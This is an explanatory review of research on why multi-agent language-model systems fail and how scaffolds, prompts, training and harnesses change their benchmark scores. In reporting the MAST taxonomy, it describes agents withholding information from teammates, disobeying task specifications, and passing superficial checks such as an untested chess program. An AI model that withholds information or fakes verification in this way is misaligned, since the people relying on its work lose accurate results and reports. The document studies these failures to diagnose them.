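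*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents a widely used catalogue of failures in multi-agent systems. The team collected execution traces, the full logs of what each agent wrote and did, from seven open-source systems, including MetaGPT and ChatDev. Experts read 150 traces without a fixed list of categories. They noted each problem, grouped similar ones and revised the groups as they read more, which produced a list of 14 failure modes called MAST.

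To test the definitions, several annotators separately labelled the same traces, then discussed their disagreements and revised the wording. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa corrects for chance agreement, which matters here because most failure modes are absent from most traces, so two people who almost always answered "absent" would usually agree. The annotators reached a kappa of 0.88, which is high, but they had helped to write the definitions, and people new to them might agree less.

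The labelled collection published with *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* contains more than 1,600 traces, too many for people to read, so a language model, OpenAI's o1, did the large-scale labelling. Its kappa against the human labels was 0.77. It found 77% of the failures that people had marked, and people had also marked 83% of the failures it reported. If it misses some failure modes more often than others, the shares below will be inaccurate.

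| Group | Failure mode | Share of labelled failures |
|---|---|---|
| System design (44.2%) | Disobeying the task specification | 11.8% |
| | Disobeying the role specification | 1.5% |
| | Repeating a finished step | 15.7% |
| | Losing the conversation history | 2.8% |
| | Not knowing when to stop | 12.4% |
| Misalignment between agents (32.3%) | Restarting the conversation | 2.2% |
| | Not asking for clarification | 6.8% |
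| | Drifting away from the task | 7.4% |
| | Withholding information | 0.85% |
| | Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% |
| | Acting against one's own reasoning | 13.2% |
| Checking the result (23.5%) | Stopping too early | 6.2% |
| | Missing or incomplete check | 8.2% |
| | Incorrect check | 9.1% |

Agents rarely stepped outside their roles. Failures at handoffs were more common, with withheld information, ignored input and missing requests for clarification making up about 10% of failures. In one trace, a supervisor agent told a second agent to log in to a phone service with the wrong kind of username. The second agent had documentation showing the right format but didn't mention it, and the supervisor didn't ask. Missing, incomplete and incorrect checks made up another 17% of failures. ChatDev wrote a chess program that passed a superficial review without being tested against the rules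 of chess.

A single agent could produce all four of the most common failure modes: repeating a step, acting against its own reasoning, failing to notice that it has finished, and disobeying the task. These four account for 53% of the labelled failures. Cemri and colleagues collected traces only from multi-agent systems, so their data can't show whether dividing the work makes these failures more frequent.

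The labels also describe symptoms. An agent might repeat a step because the scaffold dropped part of the history, the stopping rule was vague, or the base model tends to repeat itself, and each cause needs a different remedy. Cemri and colleagues found the same labels in successful runs, so a labelled problem isn't necessarily why a run failed.

### Two attempts at a cure

Changing a system and running it again is a better test of what causes its failures. Cemri and colleagues did this with ChatDev, using GPT-4o as the base model throughout. They first rewrote the role descriptions, for example so that only a senior agent could end a discussion. ChatDev then wrote 11 of 32 small programs correctly, up from 8. They then changed the workflow from a fixed sequence to a loop that ended only when the chief technology officer agent confirmed that the program satisfied every review, or when the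 loop reached a maximum number of rounds. This version wrote 13 of the programs correctly.

The success rate on the 32 small programs rose from 25.0% to 34.4% and then 40.6%, so even the best version failed on most of them. The total gain was five programs, which is less than one and a half standard errors if the runs are independent, so it may be due to chance. On the HumanEval programming problems, the two changes together added about two points to ChatDev's score of 89.6%.

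The second case separates the effect of instructions from that of roles more clearly. A system built with the AG2 framework had two agents solve 200 school mathematics problems. With GPT-4, a better prompt that included a section on verifying the answer raised accuracy from about 85% to 90%. Splitting the work among a problem solver, a coder and a verifier instead left accuracy between 85% and 86%. With GPT-4o, both changes raised accuracy from about 84% to 89%. The extra roles did not beat the better prompt with either model.

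### The same labels on other systems

The frequencies in the table depend on which systems and traces the researchers chose. An earlier revision of the paper gave 41.77%, 36.94% and 21.30% for the three groups, and *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) still cites those figures. *Maat* (2026), a proposal for checking handoffs with software, leaves out the frequencies of individual failure modes because they changed between revisions.

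Some failure modes occur only in certain kinds of team. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines agents that keep their information private and act for different people or organisations. Losing the shared history, restarting the conversation and repeating a step all require a shared process, so they don't occur in these teams. These three modes make up about a fifth of the failures in the table. The teams have other failures instead, such as an "undiscovered capability", where a teammate could have helped but nobody found out.

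Researchers have also applied the labels to newer models. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) used them for agent teams that learn their own structure, running on GPT-oss-20B and Qwen3-30B. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) matched them to three failures in a forecasting experiment. In one, the later stages of a pipeline gave a confident probability without checking that the earlier stages had found any real evidence. In another, criticism from the other agents suppressed a correct minority view. The third, in which agents settled on a midpoint, fitted no single label. The labels are evidently useful beyond the original systems, but three hand-picked cases can't show whether the original frequencies still hold.

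Error logs sometimes show that a failure had a much more mundane cause than its label suggests. *MASLab* (2025), a collection of multi-agent systems rebuilt in common software, includes AgentVerse, which starts by asking a model to list the agents to recruit. With Qwen-2.5-14B as the base model, formatting errors caused 57% of AgentVerse's failures on a set of mathematics problems and 53% on a broader test of knowledge. In those cases the system never produced a final answer. Enforcing the format in software might prevent many such failures without changing the roles.

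### What developers put into production

The systems in these studies are mostly research prototypes. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) asked developers about systems with real users. Between April and November 2025 they interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 people who build agents. Their main analysis uses the 86 survey responses that described systems in production or in a pilot. Several researchers, including Pan, worked on both this study and the failure taxonomy, so the two aren't fully independent.

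Sixteen of the 20 teams used structured workflows, in which developers define the sequence of tasks in advance. One agent, which helps clinicians obtain approval from insurers, always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity and identifies risks, but it decides how to complete each step. Only one team let its agent explore without such constraints, and that agent worked in an isolated environment where its changes had to pass rigorous automated tests.

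The teams chose workflows because they wanted control over the agent and a point at which an expert could step in. Many were adapting an existing business process. In the survey, 68% of systems took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. Interviewees said they kept runs short because the problems were difficult, the agents' planning was unpredictable and answers had to be timely.

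This shows that developers trust templates, but not that they favor teams of specialised roles, since the structured workflows included single agents with search tools as well as pipelines with more than 20 subtasks. It also doesn't show that templates make the systems reliable, because the same teams took many other precautions, which could keep a mediocre workflow in use for years. For example, one agent that investigates faults in live software can only read data and write reports for engineers. Among the survey respondents who described their evaluation methods, 74% relied on people to check the output.

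Few teams had tested whether a workflow beats a plain request. Only 39% of survey respondents had compared their agents with existing software or human work, which is a different comparison. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no benchmark and relied on methods such as user feedback and side-by-side trials of two versions.

Workflows can also make a system less reliable when its model is replaced. Prompts and scaffolds become tuned to one model's behavior and can stop working with a newer one. Some teams therefore kept an old model running alongside its replacement.

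Pan and colleagues started with teams in their own professional network and included only systems that had reached at least a pilot, so projects that failed earlier are missing. They ask readers not to treat the percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) reports a survey of people who build software-engineering agents, recruited from a wider pool. Of its 80 valid responses, 55 came through Prolific, a paid survey platform. Respondents rated how effective they thought various practices were, so the results measure professional opinion rather than the practices' effects.

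Some kinds of production failure are probably reported publicly more often than others. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* describes a catalogue of 63 production incidents that consists of runaway loops, unlimited retries, and overrun or exhausted budgets. These failures show up on a bill, but a mistake in a plausible plan may go unnoticed for a long time. Pan and colleagues found that the insurance agent's developers got feedback only through delayed consequences, such as financial losses or slower approvals for patients.

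### Anthropic's team of researchers

Companies sometimes publish more detail about their own systems than a survey can collect. In June 2025, Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* described a feature that searches the web and writes reports. A lead agent plans the research and creates subagents that search in parallel, each with its own context. Another agent then matches the claims in the report to their sources.

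A team of Claude Sonnet 4 subagents led by Claude Opus 4 beat a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on an internal test. Sonnet 4 was the smaller model, so the team didn't win by using stronger models. One task was to identify every board member of the information-technology companies in the S&P 500. The team divided up the search and succeeded, while the single agent searched slowly, one query at a time, and failed.

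The 90.2% gain is relative. If the test measured a success rate, the single agent can't have scored above 52.6%, but a rise from 10% to 19% would fit the figure as well as one from 50% to 95%. Anthropic wrote the test, built the system and sells the tokens the system uses.

Anthropic's agents typically used about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and its multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many, which implies that a team uses nearly four times as many as a single agent. On BrowseComp, a public test of finding obscure information, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic concludes that teams work "mainly because they help spend enough tokens to solve the problem". The team's 90.2% gain over a single agent came from a different test, so the 80% figure doesn't show how much of that gain was due to token use. Still, it makes a single agent with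 the same token budget an obvious control, which the comparison lacked. Such an agent would need some way to work beyond its context limit of 200,000 tokens.

The roles in this system are also only slightly specialized. The subagents all do the same kind of job on different parts of the question, much like the independent agents that did well on financial research in the tests by Kim and colleagues. At the time, Anthropic considered work with many dependencies between agents a poor fit, as well as most coding, because coding offers fewer tasks that can run in parallel.

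In *Anthropic*, a blog post that quotes the report at length, Willison (2025) says it changed his mind. He had doubted that several prompts were worth the trouble when one careful prompt would usually do. The passages he quotes describe early failures in which agents created 50 subagents for simple queries, searched endlessly for sources that didn't exist and distracted each other with updates. Anthropic responded mainly by improving its prompts. Each subagent needed an objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and clear limits to its task.

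Anthropic's later advice has been more cautious. Coleman (2026), in *Anthropic Shares Multi-Agent AI Framework for Developers*, reports that according to a January 2026 guide, a team uses 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent on equivalent tasks. In a passage quoted by panicdev (2026) in *Claude 블로그 되짚어보기 #77*, the guide adds that some teams spent months on elaborate multi-agent designs, then found that better prompting of one agent gave equivalent results. This evidence is anecdotal, but it is more credible because it runs against the company's interest in selling tokens.

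Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) recommends starting with the simplest design that could work and dividing work by what each agent needs to know rather than by type of work. The second recommendation is a direct criticism of assigning roles by job title. The report warns that a verifier told only to check whether an output is "good" will approve nearly anything.

In October 2026, Anthropic advised that using fewer subagents, and giving the main agent context and tools as it needs them, can improve quality while reducing cost and delay. In November, however, it described a team of 1,000 agents that reproduced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. A formal proof suits a large team unusually well because software can check each piece.

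### Cognition's case for one agent

In the same month that Anthropic described its research system, Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, argued against teams of agents. In a post called "Don't Build Multi-Agents", its co-founder Walden Yan wrote that agents need to share context. *Cognition / Devin*, a set of notes on the post, explains that this means sharing the full record of what earlier agents did, not just a message about the next subtask. Without the full record, agents make conflicting decisions.

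Yan's example, which also appears in jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), is building a copy of the game Flappy Bird. One agent might draw a background in the style of Super Mario while another makes a bird that neither looks nor moves like the original. A third agent then has to combine the mismatched pieces. LangChain, which sells software for building agents, calls examples like this toy examples, which is fair because they show how a team can fail but not how often. The mechanism is still plausible, and it resembles the lost information that Liu measured in handoffs and the outdated plans that PlanFence was built to catch.

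Ten months later, in April 2026, Cognition wrote that Devin now used multiple agents for a few specific purposes. In one of these, an agent reviews code that another agent has written. ZenML's *Multi-agent systems in production code generation and review at scale* reports that the reviewer finds an average of two bugs per proposed change, 58% of them severe. These are Cognition's own figures, and they don't show how many of the bugs the first agent would have found if given the same instructions to review its own work.

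The reviewer starts with a clean context, which a summary on the blog gu-log treats as central to the design. Cognition also kept part of its original rule, that only one agent at a time makes changes while the others contribute analysis. This avoids the Flappy Bird problem, because two agents never build conflicting pieces at once. A manager agent delegates larger jobs, some lasting a week, to other agents, but ZenML's summary lists delegation and communication between agents among the remaining difficulties.

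Better models may explain part of the change. On a customer page published by Anthropic, Cognition, which develops a coding agent, says inconsistency was the main failure before "today's frontier models". Some runs worked, but quality fell in long contexts and varied too much for the agent to work unsupervised. The page is marketing for Anthropic, which supplies those models, and Cognition improved its own scaffold over the same period.

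## Better instructions or a more capable model

Cognition's account can't show whether better models or a better scaffold made Devin more consistent. A controlled test avoids this problem. If S(m, x) is the score of base model m in scaffold x, the gain from a scaffold is

S(m, scaffold) − S(m, bare prompt)

Both sides of the comparison use the same weights, so the gain can't come from a more capable model. It may come from the text the model receives, the number of calls, outside software or a close fit between the scaffold and the test. Developers need to know which, because only some of these gains will carry over to a new task or model.

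### Five explanations and their controls

Each explanation for a gain has a control that would expose it.

| Possible source of the gain | Control |
|---|---|
| Better information | Give the baseline the same facts, instructions and examples |
| More computation | Let the baseline spend the same number of tokens on revisions or repeated attempts |
| Outside tools | Give the baseline the same solver, calculator or validator |
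| Tuning to the test | Freeze the scaffold and try both systems on new kinds of task |
| Organization | Keep the tools and the number of calls, but shuffle or blank the roles |

An experimenter can shuffle the roles by giving each agent another agent's description. In the dinner example, the agent with the table of driving times might get the cook's description. The experimenter can also blank the roles by replacing every description with neutral text of the same length. If the score stays the same, the descriptions weren't contributing to it. The persona experiments came close to this test on single questions, where a "law expert" did almost as well on mathematics as a "mathematics expert". ALAS differed from its baselines in nearly every row of the table, so its results provide little evidence about roles.

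Even with all these controls, it may not be possible to divide a gain cleanly between its causes. Suppose a bare prompt solves 40% of tasks, better instructions alone raise this to 60%, a checker alone raises it to 55%, and the two together raise it to 65%. The checker adds 15 points to the bare prompt but only 5 when the instructions are already better. If researchers add one change at a time, the 10 points of overlap will be attributed to whichever change they add first.

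### Better prompts and better teams

*A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) treats the searches for better prompts and for better arrangements of agents as separate lines of research. In *Multi-Agent Design* (2025), Zhou, Wan and colleagues combined the two searches in one procedure and measured the score after each stage.

The procedure starts with a single agent. An optimizer proposes new instructions, picks worked examples from the model's own correct answers and keeps whatever scores best on practice problems. The optimizer then does the same for small groups, such as an agent with a critic. Next, the procedure tries ten larger arrangements built from the more useful groups, and finally it optimizes the prompts again for the whole team.

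The table shows results for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The averages are calculated from the eight individual benchmark scores, because the averages printed in the paper are slightly different.

| Stage | Average of eight benchmarks | MATH | MBPP (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, original prompt | 63.5 | 62.3 | 68.8 |
| One agent, optimized prompt | 68.0 | 79.3 | 67.0 |
| Best small group, optimized prompts | 74.2 | 80.0 | 80.3 |
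| Best larger arrangement | 77.3 | 83.0 | 85.0 |
| Prompts optimized again for the whole team | 78.8 | 84.7 | 86.5 |

On MATH, a better prompt for one agent accounted for 17.0 of the 22.3 points gained. In the final team, nine agents answered the same question in parallel, and a further step chose the most consistent answer. The team used more computation than a single agent, but its agents did not divide the work.

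On MBPP, a better prompt for one agent didn't help, and most of the gain came with the small groups. However, the final team could run its programs on public test cases and revise them, which the single agent couldn't do. Access to this tool, rather than teamwork, may therefore explain much of the gain. The cause of the average gain of about six points from small groups is also unclear, because that stage optimized the prompts and chose the best group at the same time. The next stage kept the prompts, changed the arrangement of agents, and added about three points.

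The size of any gain also depends on how good the baseline's prompt is. In a separate comparison, Zhou and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Pro a different handwritten prompt for MATH. Both prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning, but the model scored 71.7 with this one, nine points more than the original agent in the table. The same team of agents would show a gain nine points smaller against that baseline.

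Extra computation per question explains little of the optimized team's advantage over other teams. With the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash, the optimized team used about 9,900 tokens per MATH question and scored 81.0, while an ordinary debating team used about 9,000 and scored 71.7.

Tuning is harder to rule out as a cause of the gain. The search used about 35 million tokens and chose prompts by their scores on 60 practice problems from MATH. The 100 test problems were new, but they came from the same collection and had the same marking rules. One of the winning prompts includes an instruction to show the working and then put the final answer between tags, as a single number or simplified expression. Some of the gain may therefore come from answers that were easier for the marking program to read.

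Prompts that suit one model can also fail with another. A debating team that reused the Gemini prompts with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved none of the MBPP problems, while Claude alone solved 67.5%. A team with prompts and an arrangement optimized for Claude solved 68.8%. The first team's failure probably reflects a mismatch between the prompts and the model rather than a flaw in debate itself.

Zhou and colleagues recommend optimizing each agent's prompt before adding more agents, and their results support this. But they tested models from 2024 and included no planning tasks, so the relative sizes of the gains may differ in current planning systems.

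### Examples that resemble the task

Worked examples can improve a plan by giving the model something to copy. ReAct, an influential method from 2022, shows a model two solved tasks in which written thoughts alternate with actions. Its developers credited the thoughts with improving planning. Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, found that how closely the examples resembled the task mattered much more than the thoughts did.

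In the journal version, *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* (Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati, 2025), the same three researchers added a control without any thoughts. They used ALFWorld, the simulation of household chores, which has six types of task. The standard prompt contains two examples of the type of task the agent faces. They replaced one or both with examples of another type. In another test, they replaced the thoughts with a placebo such as "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step by step".

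| Model | Standard ReAct | No thoughts | Placebo thoughts | One example of another type | Both examples of another type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 27.6% | 34.3% | 30.0% | 28.3% | 1.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 50.7% | 44.0% | 41.0% | 17.9% | 5.2% |
| GPT-4 | 26.7% | 70.0% | 36.6% | 20.0% | 3.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 56.6% | 43.3% | 30.0% | 60.0% | 6.6% |

When both examples came from another type of task, every model succeeded less than 7% of the time. A single example from the same type of task often prevented this collapse.

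Missing information could explain part of the effect. An agent that has only seen objects put down may not know the command for heating them. But Bhambri and colleagues also tested cases where the example contained every command the agent needed. When the example showed how to put one object somewhere and the task was to repeat those steps with two, GPT-3.5 Instruct's success rate fell from 52% to 9%.

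The evidence about the thoughts is mixed, although the paper concludes that their content made little difference. Claude 3 Opus's success rate fell from 56.6% to 30.0% with placebo thoughts, a drop unlikely to be due to chance even though the model attempted only 60 tasks. GPT-4, however, did far better with no thoughts at all. In the original ReAct experiments with Google's PaLM model, thoughts raised success from 45% to 71%. The same prompting method therefore helped some models and harmed another.

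These models are old, and current ones may generalize much better from an example. The control is still useful for workflow templates, which often include a sample plan. A template could do well on a benchmark because its sample closely matches the test tasks, then fail when a user asks for something slightly different. The small models that Qiao and colleagues trained to write workflows had a milder version of this problem with unfamiliar database queries.

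### Training the models inside a workflow

Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?*, tested a different claim. They changed the models' weights, so any gain could include a change in what the models can do. They used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce the kinds of output that earn a reward. Every agent in a workflow received the same reward when the team's final answer was correct.

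The researchers trained small Qwen3 models on mathematics and programming in three workflows. In the first, an evaluator could send a generator's answer back for revision. In the second, three agents answered separately and an aggregator chose or combined their answers. The third had an orchestrator, three workers and a synthesizer that wrote the final answer. The table shows the 1.7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on mathematics when each type of role had its own separately trained weights.

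| System | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| One model, one answer | 25.9% | 49.9% |
| Generator and evaluator | 28.7% | 57.6% |
| Three voters and an aggregator | 31.2% | 50.9% |
| Orchestrator, workers and synthesizer | 32.1% | 55.5% |

Training had a much larger effect than the workflow. Putting the untrained model into a workflow added three to six points, while training one model by itself added 24.

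All three trained teams beat the single trained model in this table, but that doesn't show that the agents learned to work together. As a control, Zeng and colleagues put the model they had trained alone in every role of each workflow. In the workflows with voters or an orchestrator, it matched or beat the trained teams. For those two designs, a developer could train one model in the ordinary way and add the workflow afterward.

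The generator and evaluator were the exception. When each had its own weights, they beat the control on mathematics at all three model sizes and on programming at the two smaller sizes. Their advantage in mathematics came largely from a limit of 5,120 tokens per answer. The evaluator learned to send back answers that the limit had cut off, and the generator learned to complete them on the next turn.

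A simpler system could reproduce much of this benefit. At the two larger sizes, a fixed rule that retried every unfinished answer worked about as well as the trained evaluator. Letting the single trained model write a longer answer also closed most of its gap with the team of models at those sizes. The strategy the team learned was useful, but mainly as a way around a length limit that a developer could raise.

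Zeng and colleagues trained each configuration only once and didn't equalize the number of tokens. Their agents also had no tools, so the results may not apply to teams that search for information or carry out long plans.

### Which gains last as models improve

Early language models planned so poorly that scaffolds had a lot of room to improve their results. In *PlanBench*, Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022) gave models the rules for moving colored blocks, one solved problem and a new problem. In results added in 2023, GPT-4 produced valid plans for 206 of 600 problems (34.3%). The older InstructGPT-3 produced 41.

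The researchers then disguised the problems by renaming the actions and objects. Picking up a block became "attack", for example, and stacking became "overcome". The logical structure was the same, so the problems would have been no harder for a conventional planning program. GPT-4 solved only 26 of 600 with misleading words and 12 with random strings of characters. Valmeekam and colleagues infer that GPT-4 had relied on familiar patterns in the original problems rather than on the rules.

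Newer models need much less help with formal planning. In the tests by Corrêa and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly better than the strongest conventional planner. Those tasks differ from PlanBench's, so the results aren't directly comparable. But a scaffold that mainly compensated for GPT-4's weakness at formal planning would help less today.

Some recent scaffolds lose their benefit with stronger models. The agent team tested by Sourati and colleagues helped GPT-5.5 but lowered the scores of newer models. But GAVEL still greatly improved GPT-5.6 Sol's household plans.

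The likely reason is that the two scaffolds provided different kinds of help. The agent team mainly got models to look at the data, which stronger models do without being told. GAVEL's software simulated every action, which can help even a good planner. This explanation is tentative because GPT-5.6 Sol's low score without GAVEL also left a lot of room for improvement. The 45% threshold proposed by Kim and colleagues accounts only for room for improvement, not for the kind of help a scaffold provides.

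### One model, two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar games, each with several levels. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on it in November 2026, according to the *Results* list kept by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark. The same model scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to an ARC Prize figure quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

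ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes the two setups, which it calls harnesses (scaffolds). With the Standard harness, a model carries forward notes it chose to keep. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so the model can reuse earlier work. Both descriptions are about memory, and neither mentions roles or a workflow template.

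ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a similar gap for the previous version. The table also includes Claude Fable 5.2. Its Standard score comes from another Mowshowitz article, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026), and its higher score comes from ARC Prize. Fable presumably used the Provider Adapter for the higher score, since that score is so far above the Standard one.

| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
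|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.7% |

The GPT-6 Astra run cost less with the Provider Adapter ($19,000) than with the Standard harness ($26,000), so a larger budget doesn't explain the gap. The model more likely benefited from better access to its own earlier work. ARC Prize observed that it summarized each game as logical rules and invented a shorthand for them. The model may lose some of this work if it has to rely on notes.

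The choice of harness also changes how far apart models appear, and sometimes which one scores higher. Upgrading from GPT-6 to GPT-6.2 added 7.6 points with the Standard harness but only 0.1 with the Provider Adapter, where there was almost no room to improve. Claude Fable 5.2 scored about nine points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra with the Standard harness but about two points lower with the Provider Adapter.

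OpenAI had noticed the effect of memory a few months earlier. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the company's surprise that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved long-standing problems in mathematics, scored so low. The scores tripled when OpenAI turned on two settings, one that retained the model's reasoning and one that condensed long conversations. In one game, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels, while no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. OpenAI chose that example and benefits from higher scores, but ARC Prize also found a large effect when it later tested GPT-6 Astra.

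GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, up from the 0.43% that ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported for GPT-5.5 in May 2026. Most of the improvement since May therefore came without the adapter, so the headline of The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* goes too far. The adapter then let the model make fuller use of abilities it already had.

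For someone who just needs a good plan, the source of a gain matters less than its size and cost. A travel agency benefits from correct itineraries whether they come from a better prompt, a price calculator or a team of agents. It still has a financial reason to try the controls, since a better prompt might match the team's results for less money.

An evaluator has to be more careful about what a score describes. Someone who treated 100% as a fixed property of GPT-6.2 Astra would expect too much of it in software that discards its reasoning between requests, while someone who had seen only the 70.3% would underestimate it. Underestimating is the more serious mistake when checking for dangerous abilities, because a user could later give the model a better scaffold without changing its weights.
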